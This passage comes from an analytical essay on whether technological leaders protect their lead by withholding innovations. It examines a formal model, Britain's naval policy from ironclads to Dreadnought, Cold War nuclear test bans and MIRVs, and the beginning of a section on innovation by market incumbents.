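| 5 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 249 |
| 6 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

If the leader fields everything, the two sides tie in period 3. If it withholds as much as possible, they tie in period 6, though the follower is only about one point behind in period 5. The leader can't delay the tie further, because the follower already gets no help from it. Without the ceiling, the leader would stay ahead forever under either policy. Its capacity would be 1.2 times the follower's if it fielded everything and twice the follower's if it withheld as much as possible.

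When technology has a ceiling, withholding weapons gives the leader a larger reserve in case of war and also makes its visible lead last longer. A leader that needs to be 20 percent ahead in fielded weapons has that lead for five periods if it withholds and for two if it doesn't. Without a ceiling, the leader gains only the reserve, because its advantage in fielded weapons ends up the same whether or not it withholds.

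The gain is smaller with the payoffs used above, under which a larger visible lead is worth more. A perfectly patient leader now makes up its initial loss from withholding by period 4, instead of needing 19 periods. But both policies end in a tie, so there is less to gain in total. Measured against being tied throughout, the leader gains about 11 percent more from maximum withholding than from fielding everything. It prefers maximum withholding if its discount factor is above about 0.935, compared with 0.95 for the same two policies without the ceiling.

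Suppose there is no chance of war. Without a ceiling on technology, a leader would only lose by withholding weapons. With a ceiling, a perfectly patient leader still does about 3 percent better by withholding, but a slightly impatient one, with a discount factor of 0.98, prefers to field everything.

The ceiling also makes some of the leader's research less urgent. Under maximum withholding, the leader needs no more than its original 200 until period 3. It could stop inventing in periods 1 and 2, resume in period 3, and field the same weapons throughout. Slowing research would work as well as withholding in peacetime and might be cheaper, but it would leave the leader with a smaller reserve to bring out in a war.

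### If copying takes longer

These results assume that the follower can copy a weapon one period after it enters service. If copying takes three periods instead, a leader that fields everything in the example with the ceiling keeps its lead until period 5, so maximum withholding delays the tie by only one period. If copying takes four periods, withholding doesn't help, because by the time the follower could copy the leader's original 200, it would have reached 207 by itself.

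A leader generally needs to fear imitation only if its lead is larger than what the follower could invent in the time it takes to copy. The threat from imitation therefore depends on how slow copying is compared with the follower's own research.

Copying advanced weapons can be very slow. In *Selective Disclosure*, a study of when states should reveal military technology, Mahnken (2020) describes a 1984 CIA report that predicted the Soviet Union would probably not deploy stealth aircraft until the 1990s, because it took about a decade to develop a new system. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that imitation has become harder as weapons have become more complex. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to build jet fighters that rival American ones.

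Blanken's article, by contrast, describes China's J-31 fighter as only marginally inferior to the American F-22 and F-35 and probably based on technology stolen from both. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) also replied to Gilli and Gilli's article in *Correspondence*. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) accepts that Gilli and Gilli have a strong case for the most advanced systems, but points out that much military technology is far easier to master. So a state may still benefit from withholding a simpler weapon, even if withholding a stealth fighter achieves little.

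The time needed to copy a weapon is also uncertain. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models a state that tries to acquire a new military technology, succeeds with some probability in each round, and may need many rounds. After the Second World War, the United States knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb but expected it to take a long time. The Soviet Union succeeded in 1949. A leader that trusts such an estimate may field every weapon it can build and lose its lead earlier than it planned.

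### Secret weapons

Blanken and Lepore assume complete information, so each state knows what the other could field. In practice, a state usually withholds a weapon by keeping it secret, and a secret weapon can't deter anyone. Mahnken quotes Ronald Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth: "There's no deterrence in a black program." A rival that doesn't know about the leader's hidden weapons may become overconfident and start a war it would otherwise have avoided.

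In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long describe the choice to reveal a secret capability as a trade-off between gaining political advantage in peacetime and keeping the capability effective in war. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when the adversary may not be able to counter it. By this reasoning, a leader should worry less about showing a weapon that its rivals can neither counter nor copy.

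A state can also show a weapon without revealing how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, suggests that a state could show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical data secret. This would give it much of the direct gain from fielding the missile with less of the imitation effect. In the model, by contrast, a rival can fully copy whatever a state fields.

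A state can also put a weapon into service and hide it. The US Air Force declared the F-117 stealth aircraft operational in October 1983 but didn't unveil it until November 1988. The Soviet Union knew from the American press that the United States was working on stealth, but it lacked precise information. For five years, the United States therefore had a weapon that was ready for war but hard to copy. Secrecy also limited the aircraft's use. According to Mahnken, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger kept it out of a 1986 attack on Libya because he was reluctant to reveal it.

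A weapon may be of little use in a war if the state has hidden it from its own forces. France developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy in the 1860s that its army had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun had minimal impact on the Franco-Prussian War. If weapons in reserve perform much worse than weapons in service, the leader gains less from holding them back than the model implies. Secrecy also added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the cost of America's B-2 stealth bomber.

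Secrecy can also fail. In 1981, eight years before the B-2 first flew, the FBI discovered that an engineer had sold information about the bomber's radar to the Soviet Union.

In the model, what the leader reveals can only help the follower. But a follower may respond by wasting money on countermeasures. The Soviet Union built the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile, both very expensive, in response to American programmes for fast, high-flying aircraft. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft, and the MiG-25 and SA-5 were poorly suited to stopping the low-flying bombers it used instead. A leader may therefore gain by revealing a weapon, especially one it doesn't intend to build.

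### When the gap affects the risk of war

Blanken and Lepore assume a fixed probability of war, so in their model a leader can't decide to attack because it expects to lose its lead. In Bas and Coe's model, such an attack is more likely if the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. They argue that this happened in New Zealand's Musket Wars in the early 19th century, when Maori tribes with newly acquired muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none.

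Fielding every available weapon can create such a shift. In the example, the follower's capacity doubles in a single period, rising from half of the leader's to more than four-fifths. The leader might prefer to fight before this happens. Withholding weapons slows the shift, which gives the leader less reason to attack. A ceiling on technology makes the shift last, because the leader can't pull ahead again once the follower has caught up.

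Withholding weapons may make the leader less likely to attack, but a follower that underestimates the leader's hidden strength may be more likely to attack. The model assumes that the risk of war is the same under every policy, although even a small difference could easily matter more to the leader than the few thousandths per period it gains from withholding in the example.

### Who decides what to field

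Blanken and Lepore treat each state as a single decision-maker that can stick to a plan for many periods. Mahnken instead describes a state as a collection of organisations with different interests. Many scientists want to publish. The officials who buy weapons want to show results to keep their funding, while security officials want to hide as much as possible. The armed forces also like secrecy, but they need to practise with their weapons.

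Elections and budgets can also lead a state to reveal a weapon for reasons that have little to do with how quickly a rival could copy it. In August 1980, during the presidential campaign, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing stealth technology. He did so partly to deflect criticism of President Carter's decision to cancel the B-1 bomber, and partly because the F-117 would soon need a budget too large to hide.

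Even a united government may not control the technology it wants to withhold. According to Blanken, the Victorian navy could largely control what the royal shipyards produced, but much of today's most advanced technology comes from start-ups that the government can hardly influence. If these companies sell it openly, a rival can copy it. A government that kept the same technology out of its own forces would then be weaker in peacetime without having slowed its rival.

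## Did Britain protect its naval lead by holding back new ships?

From the 1850s to 1914, Britain had the world's largest navy, yet it often let other countries build new kinds of warship first. Blanken and Lepore interpret this as Britain holding back technology so that rivals would have less to copy. Warship design changed so fast in this period that the prime minister William Gladstone compared it to fashions in ladies' hats, and nothing suggested that warships were near their limits. The case therefore tests withholding but not the effect of a ceiling.

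Britain also had a reason to wait that was unrelated to copying. A new type of ship can make most of a fleet built over decades nearly worthless at once. Suppose the leader has 40 battleships and the follower has 20 when a new type makes them all obsolete. If the leader then builds four of the new type a year and the follower builds three, after five years the leader has 20 and the follower has 15. The leader's advantage has fallen from 2:1 to 4:3, even though it built more ships than the follower every year.

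### The French ironclad

Baldwin Walker, who was in charge of ship design as Surveyor of the Navy, argued for holding back in an 1858 minute that historians often quote. He wrote that because Britain had so large a navy, it was not in its interest to make any important change that would require a new class of very costly ships until foreign powers built such ships. Britain would then have to follow.

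France forced the change that same year by starting *Gloire*, a wooden ship with iron armour. In November 1858, after Walker and others had pressed for a response, the Board of Admiralty called for designs for an armoured wooden ship of about the same size. It eventually chose an iron hull instead, for *Warrior*, which was larger and faster than *Gloire* and entered service in 1861.

This fits Walker's policy, but it isn't withholding in Blanken and Lepore's sense, because Britain had no better ironclad in reserve. The Admiralty also doubted the technology. It had begun an iron-hulled frigate, *Simoom*, in the 1840s, but gunnery tests suggested that iron shattered dangerously when hit, and *Simoom* became a troopship. Walker himself reportedly believed that iron hulls would never replace wooden ones.

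Waiting was also risky, because *Gloire* entered service in 1860 and for about a year France had a seagoing ironclad and Britain had none. Britain also kept changing its own ironclad designs. It ordered two smaller and cheaper ironclads in December 1859, and Walker's later plans for the *Valiant* class took account of public and professional criticism of *Warrior*, according to *Policy Pitfalls of Great Britain's Early Ironclads*.

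### Did Britain delay the submarine?

The clearest statement of a policy of holding back new ships is an internal memorandum on submarines that Admiral Arthur Wilson, the Controller of the Navy, wrote in January 1901. Wilson recalled seeing a well-designed submarine in about 1879. He wrote that the Admiralty stopped encouraging its inventor after experiments showed that the submarine was practical, and that it examined later designs carefully and quietly dropped them too. He claimed that this had delayed the submarine by about 20 years, and that the Admiralty had earlier delayed submarine mines by half a century. Rodriguez, Blanken and Lepore quote the memorandum at length in their 2017 article.

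Britain thought it was giving up very little by holding back submarines, and the Admiralty wasn't saving them as a useful weapon for later. Submarines, mines and torpedoes gave weaker navies a cheap way to threaten British battleships and break a blockade. In April 1900, George Goschen, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that the submarine was essentially a weapon for naval powers on the defensive. He said Britain had to look elsewhere for its reply because "one submarine boat cannot fight another" (Hansard, 1900). Britain's view differs from Blanken and Lepore's model, in which a leader that withholds a weapon makes itself weaker in peacetime.

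In February 1901, H. O. Arnold-Forster, the Admiralty's parliamentary secretary, agreed that discouraging submarines had been the right policy but wrote that it was no longer possible. He recommended "unostentatious progress" instead. Blanken and his co-authors link this reversal to the start of the naval race with Germany, which had passed laws to expand its fleet in 1898 and 1900.

The dates suggest instead that France prompted Britain to order submarines. According to *BR 3043*, a Royal Navy history of its submarines, the Admiralty ordered its first boats in December 1900, before Wilson wrote his memorandum. It kept the order quiet. When a member of Parliament asked that month about the submarines in France's new naval programme and whether the Admiralty was planning its own experiments, its spokesman replied, "I cannot say," according to Hansard. The government announced the order for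 five boats on 1 March 1901. France's 1901 budget provided for 23 more submarines, while Germany didn't order its first until 1905.

Wilson's claim of a 20-year delay is also doubtful. British inventors and shipyards kept working on submarines without the Admiralty's support. In 1879 the clergyman George Garrett had a steam-powered submarine built at Birkenhead. It could run about two miles underwater on the heat stored in its boiler, but it disappeared while its crew was ashore at night. Garrett then worked for the Swedish engineer Torsten Nordenfelt, who sold four submarines to Greece, Turkey and Russia. A yard at Barrow, in north-west England, built three of them. *BR 3043* calls Nordenfelt's submarines a complete failure when fully submerged, because they couldn't keep level.

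French and American inventors faced the same problem. The French navy launched *Gustave-Zédé* in 1893, but she needed years of alterations to become serviceable. The first two boats with real promise were *Narval*, which took at least 15 minutes to dive, and one designed by John Holland. Holland had built his first submarine in America in 1875 and sold his ninth design to the US Navy in April 1900. France and the United States were making progress through their own research, which a leader can't slow by giving them less to copy.

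British experiments in the 1880s might still have solved the problem of stability sooner and helped everyone. But according to *BR 3043*, Britain probably wouldn't have advanced much faster by experimenting. If that is right, Britain's restraint can't have delayed its rivals by many years.

Waiting saved Britain money. Britain bought Holland's submarine design, and his company promised to pass on any improvements made in America. Britain's first Holland boat began its sea trials in April 1902, some months before the first American boat of the same design. With submarines, then, Britain behaved more like a follower that let others pay for the early failures than like a leader hiding its inventions.

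By 1914 Britain had more submarines than Germany. Blanken and his co-authors add that German submarines were probably cruder than they would have been if Britain had developed the technology earlier. But German submarines can't have been far behind Britain's. At the end of 1913, the Admiralty discovered that Germany was spending nearly all its submarine money on large double-hulled boats suited to distant operations, and it responded by designing a new class about the same size as its existing E class.

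### *Dreadnought* and Fisher's advice

Fisher, who led the navy as First Sea Lord from 1904 to 1910, gave the best-known description of how the leading naval power should wait. In 1912, after retiring, he advised putting off each new ship until the last moment. Once a rival had started a ship that it could no longer change, Britain should "plunge" with a design 50 percent better. Britain's money and fast shipyards would let it finish at least as soon as the rival, which would have spent its money on an inferior ship. Historians also use "plunging" more broadly, for Fisher's attempts to steer technical change through close ties with armaments firms.

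Fisher's most famous ship, *Dreadnought*, fits this advice poorly. Britain began building her in October 1905 and finished her in December 1906. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, she carried ten twelve-inch guns and could make 21 knots. Earlier battleships had only a few guns of the largest size and many smaller ones. *Dreadnought* was also the first battleship with steam turbines. She reduced the value of every older battleship, and Britain had more of those than any other country.

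John Brooks, in *Dreadnought* (2007), points out that Britain departed from its earlier practice of reacting to foreign innovations when it built HMS Dreadnought. Ross (2010), in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, summarises the argument that Britain could have kept improving its existing type of battleship and relied on its shipyards to respond if another country made a radical change. By moving first, Britain provoked the rivalry it wanted to avoid. Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, at first saw an excellent opportunity, because both countries would be starting the new type almost from zero.

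Germany began four dreadnoughts in 1907 and completed the first, *Nassau*, in October 1909. By then Britain had four, plus three battlecruisers, which were faster ships with similar guns but thinner armour. When war began in August 1914, the British Empire had 20 dreadnought battleships and nine battlecruisers in service, while Germany had about 13 dreadnought battleships and four battlecruisers. Britain had kept an advantage of about 1.7 to one in these ships, compared with roughly two to one in older battleships. Tirpitz came to regret his optimism as Britain outspent and outbuilt Germany. *Dreadnought* may have narrowed Britain's lead, but Germany had already committed to a large fleet in 1898 and 1900, so the ship can't account for the whole naval race.

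Britain could have waited for Germany to move first and still finished ahead only if it built faster. *Dreadnought* took 14 months to build and Germany's *Nassau* about 26, a gap that would have let Britain start almost a year later. But Britain had saved time on *Dreadnought* by using guns ordered for earlier ships. *Bellerophon*, the first of the next British class, took as long as *Nassau*, and at that pace Britain would have had no time to wait.

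Britain also couldn't keep the idea to itself. In 1903, the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published plans for a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns, and an American officer proposed a similar ship. Ross thinks Fisher must have known of both. Japan began *Satsuma*, originally planned with a single size of heavy gun, five months before Britain began *Dreadnought*. The United States had already approved *South Carolina*, which had eight 12-inch guns. Both ships entered service in 1910. If Britain had waited, its older fleet might have kept its value for about three more years, provided that no other country sped up its own shipbuilding.

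Ross disagrees with Brooks about what Britain should have done. Britain had also ordered *Invincible*, the first battlecruiser, in the 1905 programme. Ross argues that with such a fast ship on the way, building more slow battleships would have been pointless and taught the navy nothing new. Fisher cared more about battlecruisers and submarines than about battleships. Ross suggests that *Dreadnought* may have been meant partly to prove that turbines worked in a large warship. Fisher may also have hoped to protect Britain's lead by showing how quickly it could build such a ship, stunning rivals into hesitating over their own.

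### Policy or thrift?

In their 2017 article, Rodriguez, Blanken and Lepore describe Britain as deliberately hindering or speeding up submarine technology "with strategic acumen." The record as a whole looks less coherent. Walker, Wilson and Fisher all argued for some form of waiting, but they did so over more than 50 years and for different reasons. Walker wanted to avoid replacing an expensive fleet, Wilson wanted to discourage a weapon that favoured weaker navies, and Fisher wanted rivals to commit themselves first.

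Thrift explains much of the same behaviour. The historian Jon Sumida argues that a looming financial crisis forced Britain to rethink how it provided for its navy in the early 1900s. Ross reports that another historian, Charles Fairbanks, attributes both *Dreadnought* and *Invincible* largely to the wish to save money and improve gunnery by using fewer types of gun. A government short of money might put off a new type of ship in one decade and build one in the next, without planning to control what its rivals could copy.

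Evidence that Britain kept better designs ready but unused would help show whether it was holding them back or just saving money. The submarine seems the best candidate for such a design, since Wilson wrote that the Admiralty had tested submarine designs and dropped them. But when the Admiralty decided to build submarines, it bought an American design. Britain probably gained by letting others take the technical risks, but there is little evidence that it kept its lead by hiding what it could already build.

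### From battleships to stealth fighters

Rodriguez, Blanken and Lepore applied their reading of the British case to the United States. They argued that America had greatly advanced fighter technology with the F-22 and F-35, begun in 1986 and 1994, although no one was then challenging it in the air. In their view, the programmes were very expensive and gave China something to copy, and America should instead develop cutting-edge research more selectively and decide strategically when to deploy the results. They also wanted America to introduce new technology in a way that makes rivals spend money on research that they can't recover, much as Fisher wanted Britain's rivals to waste money on inferior ships.

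Many people in defence complain about the "valley of death," the gap in which new technologies fail to get from research into service. Under the 2017 proposal, officials would deliberately use this gap to hold some technologies back. They would also review foreign purchases of American companies more strictly, since holding back a weapon achieves little if a rival can buy the firm that developed it.

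Gilli and Gilli dispute the assumption behind this advice, that countries can catch up cheaply by copying the leader. They point out that Germany succeeded in matching *Dreadnought*, whereas China has had trouble with stealth fighters. They argue that copying is harder now because modern weapons are more complex, and that this outweighs the help copiers get from globalisation and better communications.

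Advanced weapons are hard to copy partly because engineers never write down much of what they know. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who observed that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Small imperfections also matter more in an advanced weapon. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they write that a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter like the F-35. They judged that China was behind in engines, aerospace software and stealth, and that engine trouble had affected even its less advanced J-15.

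Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, objected to comparing stealth with *Dreadnought*. In The Diplomat, he argued that the ship's designers had mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, whereas stealth required cutting-edge research. Precision-guided weapons are a closer modern equivalent, and China seems to have mastered them better than stealth. Farley also thinks many countries could build cruise or ballistic missiles if they chose to spend the money. Export controls and patents can slow the spread of such weapons, while the legal arms trade may spread know-how more effectively than spying.

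Other writers expected China to do better than Gilli and Gilli suggested. The Soviet Union never matched American military technology, but the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) warned that China might. A later Spectator opinion article, *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, claims that China has caught up with and even overtaken the West. It opens with Pakistan's claims about shooting down Indian aircraft, which are weak evidence of how well China can copy a stealth fighter.

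China has built stealth fighters since *Dreadnought* became a model for American policy. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22, and by 2025 the J-35, a development of the J-31, was flying from a Chinese aircraft carrier. These dates don't show how the aircraft compare or how much China copied. If China needed more than a decade to copy the F-22, the United States would have gained little by keeping it out of service for a few years, since China could have used the time for its own research. And if China now leads in some weapons through its own research, the United States couldn't have prevented that by holding back new weapons.

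Withholding a weapon is most useful if rivals could copy it quickly but wouldn't soon invent it themselves. Stealth fighters were slow to copy. *Dreadnought* was quick to copy, but other navies already had the idea. Precision-guided weapons may have been a better candidate, but the United States could hardly keep them in reserve and also use them in the Gulf War of 1991.

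## Did limits on nuclear tests protect an American lead?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests, whereas Britain had acted alone when it tried to influence naval technology. A test limit slows both sides' weapons development, because designers learn much less about a warhead they can't explode. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but allowed them underground. American officials supported it partly because they expected it to prolong the American lead.

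### The hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to ignite a much more powerful fusion reaction. That October, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against it.

Some of the committee's reasons were technical. Only full-scale tests could show whether the bomb would work, though the committee put the chance of success within five years at better than even. It also wasn't clear that the bomb would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs. The moral objection was that using it would mean killing vast numbers of civilians. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States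 to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought existing instruments could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

The majority doubted that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, and thought America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate response if it did. Both of the committee's technical forecasts were too cautious. President Truman ordered work on the bomb in January 1950, and the United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion fuel in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. America's lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts.

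The United States was ahead in 1949 and still had more to invent. The committee saw no limit to the power of a hydrogen bomb except the difficulty of delivering it. It argued for restraint on grounds of danger and morality, not because it expected a ceiling. Soviet physicists had begun work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision, so American restraint alone would probably not have prevented a Soviet one. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, nevertheless judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. Nobody tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, so no one can know whether it would have slowed both sides.

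### Warhead design approaches its limits

Ten years later, warhead design had much less room to improve. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT. America's B41 bomb, which entered service around 1960, weighed only slightly more and could release up to 25 million tonnes, over 1,600 times the energy. Designers couldn't repeat that gain, because a kilogram of nuclear fuel holds a limited amount of energy and some of a bomb's weight has to go to other parts.

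Larger explosions also bring diminishing returns. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb eight times as powerful destroys only four times the area. Consistent with this rule, the General Advisory Committee expected a hydrogen bomb to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area.

In 1958, the US government debated whether to stop nuclear tests. The Defense Department expected the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States at the "practicable limits" of warhead design whether or not tests continued. In a paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, it called the difference "a matter of time differential only". It added that a breakthrough beyond those limits would favour whichever country kept up more research and guarded its findings better.

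Another American paper, written after that year's Hardtack tests and also published by the Office of the Historian, concluded that the United States would have had a much greater relative advantage if testing had stopped earlier. The Soviet Union was progressing faster and would approach America's capability if testing continued. Hardtack had already met nearly all the important military requirements, and the main problems in missile defence were now in electronics. This resembles the earlier argument that a leader should slow both sides when its advantage is expected to shrink.

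A scientific working group led by the physicist Hans Bethe couldn't agree on whether a halt to nuclear tests would help the United States. In its report, also in the Office of the Historian's records, the group expected Soviet capability to improve through leaks and espionage during a halt. In the terms used earlier, own research would slow while diffusion continued. The group also thought the effect on the weapons laboratories would depend partly on whether their staff believed the halt was permanent.

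The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued to the Senate in August 1963 that the treaty would "retard Soviet progress and thereby prolong the duration of our technological superiority." Underground tests were harder and more expensive, and the United States had much more experience with them. McNamara added that a complete ban with proper inspection would serve the purpose even better. The journalist I. F. Stone quoted this testimony in The New York Review of Books in 1970.

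McNamara's argument assumed that the United States was ahead, but that was true only for some types of weapon. The United States led in small and medium-sized warheads, which released more energy for their weight than Soviet ones. The Soviet Union led in very large bombs, and had exploded one that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) estimated at about 58 million tonnes of TNT. An effective test ban would protect the American lead in smaller warheads, but McCone (1963), in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone*, warned that it would also preserve the Soviet lead in the heaviest weapons.

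The Joint Chiefs had opposed an earlier draft because they thought the Soviet Union would secretly run tests too small to detect while the United States obeyed the ban. They argued that only energetic testing in all environments could keep the United States ahead. McNamara won their support for the final treaty after days of discussion. According to his press chief, whom Stone quotes, the Chiefs accepted that unlimited testing was letting the Soviet Union narrow the gap.

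TIME reported that Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, told senators that signing the test ban treaty had been a mistake and that ratifying it would be a greater one. One of his most serious objections was that banning atmospheric tests would interfere with missile defence. In testimony quoted in TIME's *Defense*, he warned that an effective defence could upset the strategic balance. According to a Senate speech in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Teller was the only witness who didn't believe that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. If he was right, limiting tests would have protected a Soviet lead.

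McNamara conceded that the treaty would prevent the United States from developing a 100-megaton bomb, but he didn't think it needed one. He also conceded that underground tests couldn't reproduce the way high-altitude explosions black out radar. TIME reported that American designers would have to work around that uncertainty.

The Soviet Union had less obvious reasons to accept a treaty that American officials expected to keep it behind. Stone thought the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was desperate to escape the cost of the arms race and raise living standards. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, and the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war a few months earlier. A follower may accept a slowdown that keeps it behind if it gets something it values more.

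### Testing moves underground

The Joint Chiefs demanded "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing underground nuclear test programs" in return for supporting the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and the United States began testing heavily underground.

In 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission told Stone that the United States had carried out 98 tests before the treaty and 210 since. It counted 126 Soviet tests before the treaty and three since, plus 35 "seismic signals" that it declined to call tests. These figures covered only announced tests, and Stone warned that they were too low. A Swedish seismic station had reported about twice as many Soviet tests since the treaty.

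Figures released since then show a different pattern. By the end of 1962, the United States had carried out about 300 tests, almost a hundred of them that year, and the Soviet Union about 220. From 1964 to 1969, the United States averaged about 46 tests a year and the Soviet Union about 16. Both were testing much less than in 1962, an exceptional year. But compared with each country's average up to 1962, the United States was testing almost three times as often, while the Soviet pace had hardly changed. The American share of the two countries' tests rose from under 60 percent to about 75 percent.

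This fits McNamara's prediction that testing underground would burden the Soviet Union more. But a test count measures effort and is weak evidence of what each side learned. Even without a treaty, the United States might have tested more than the Soviet Union because it was richer. Burr and Montford (2003) conclude in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

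The treaty didn't limit missiles. When McNamara testified, the United States had more than 500 missiles and planned to have over 1,700 by 1966, while the Soviet Union had about 75 intercontinental missiles by one estimate. By the first agreement to limit strategic arms in 1972, the Soviet build-up had turned American superiority into parity, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. Even if the treaty prolonged America's lead in warhead design, it couldn't preserve the larger military lead that the design lead was meant to support.

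### Several warheads on one missile

As warheads became lighter, one missile could carry several and aim each at a different target. The military called these warheads multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. They made better use of a missile's capacity, because eight small warheads destroy about twice the area of one warhead with the same total energy. They also made an attack harder for missile defences to stop. According to Stone, underground testing had helped the United States perfect MIRVs.

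In 1969, the US House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments considered resolutions for a joint US-Soviet moratorium on MIRVs, which more than a hundred members of Congress had sponsored. According to the Stimson Center, John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, defended MIRVs as insurance against Soviet missile defences and said the United States could trade them away later. The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970.

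The Soviet Union followed in 1974. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, finds that the Soviet land-based force had caught up with America's by about the mid-1970s. By then, the United States had finished deploying its land-based MIRVs, with about 2,200 warheads, while the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year. At that rate, it could add as many warheads as the whole American land-based force had in less than four and a half years.

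The Soviet Union could gain more from MIRVs than the United States could, because its land-based missiles were larger and could each carry more warheads. The United States had a lead of about four years, but using it gave the Soviet Union both a reason to develop MIRVs and an example to follow.

*Diverting the Arms Race*, a historical study, argues that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger gambled on MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would deploy its own. Kissinger came close to admitting this at a press briefing in December 1974, when he said of 1969 and 1970, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*, 2009).

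The damage to America's position is easy to exaggerate. Land-based missiles were only one part of each arsenal, and the United States also put MIRVs on its submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon's historians describe large, accurate Soviet missiles as a growing threat to America's land-based force, but Podvig doubts that the Soviet Union could have destroyed that force in a surprise attack. A moratorium might have failed anyway. Once either side had tested MIRVs, the other could hardly tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. The Soviet Union might also have developed MIRVs regardless, since it had its own reasons to want more warheads on its big missiles.

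### A complete ban

The United States conducted its last explosive nuclear test in 1992. In 1996, President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. The Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

Supporters argued that the treaty would lock in an American advantage. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China 45. Another ten tests would increase America's total by about 1 percent and China's by 22 percent. Tests aren't equally informative, but a country that has done few probably has more to learn from the next one. The United States could also spend more than its rivals on the computers and lasers that partly replace nuclear tests.

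Opponents thought a ban would erode America's advantage. Warheads age and experienced designers retire, so a country's capacity can decline even if its rivals don't advance. Caspar Weinberger, a former defense secretary, argued at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's final hearing that only explosive tests could show that the weapons still worked. Opponents also feared secret low-yield tests, as the Joint Chiefs had in 1963.

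The models discussed earlier leave out the first danger because they assume that a leader that stops inventing at least keeps its present level. This danger is hard to check for, because the most direct way to find out whether American weapons have become less reliable since 1992 would be to explode one, which the United States no longer does.

The dispute returned in October 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or tests of missiles. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that the specialists he covered agreed that other countries would respond to full American tests with their own, which would give them a chance to catch up.

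Administration officials made the opposite argument. In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said the United States would match low-yield tests by China and Russia and would not "remain at an intolerable disadvantage". He cited a small seismic event in June 2020, which he said was almost certainly a Chinese explosion in a large underground cavity. China denied it. The organisation that monitors the test ban found no event consistent with a nuclear test, but its head said it could detect only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*).

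Another State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, later told senators that the government hadn't decided what form any testing would take, according to *SUA evaluează reluarea testelor nucleare. Ce spune oficialul Departamentului de Stat*, Mediafax's Romanian summary of a Reuters report. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to get better at detecting hidden tests. In one experiment, it set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a muffled nuclear blast (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

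## Do market leaders innovate more slowly than their challengers?

Market leaders often innovate more slowly than their challengers, but the main explanations have little to do with giving rivals less to copy. A leader's new product takes some sales away from its existing products, which reduces its incentive to innovate. But the leader also has the most to lose if a challenger invents the new product first. Economists have argued for decades about which incentive is stronger.

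### One invention, two incentives

Suppose one firm, the incumbent, is the only seller of a product that costs 8 per unit to make. If it sells *Q* units a year, it can charge 12 − *Q* for each. It makes the most profit, 4 a year, by selling two units at 10. A new process would lower the cost to 6. The incumbent would then sell three units at 9 and make a profit of 9 a year, so the new process is worth 5 a year to it.

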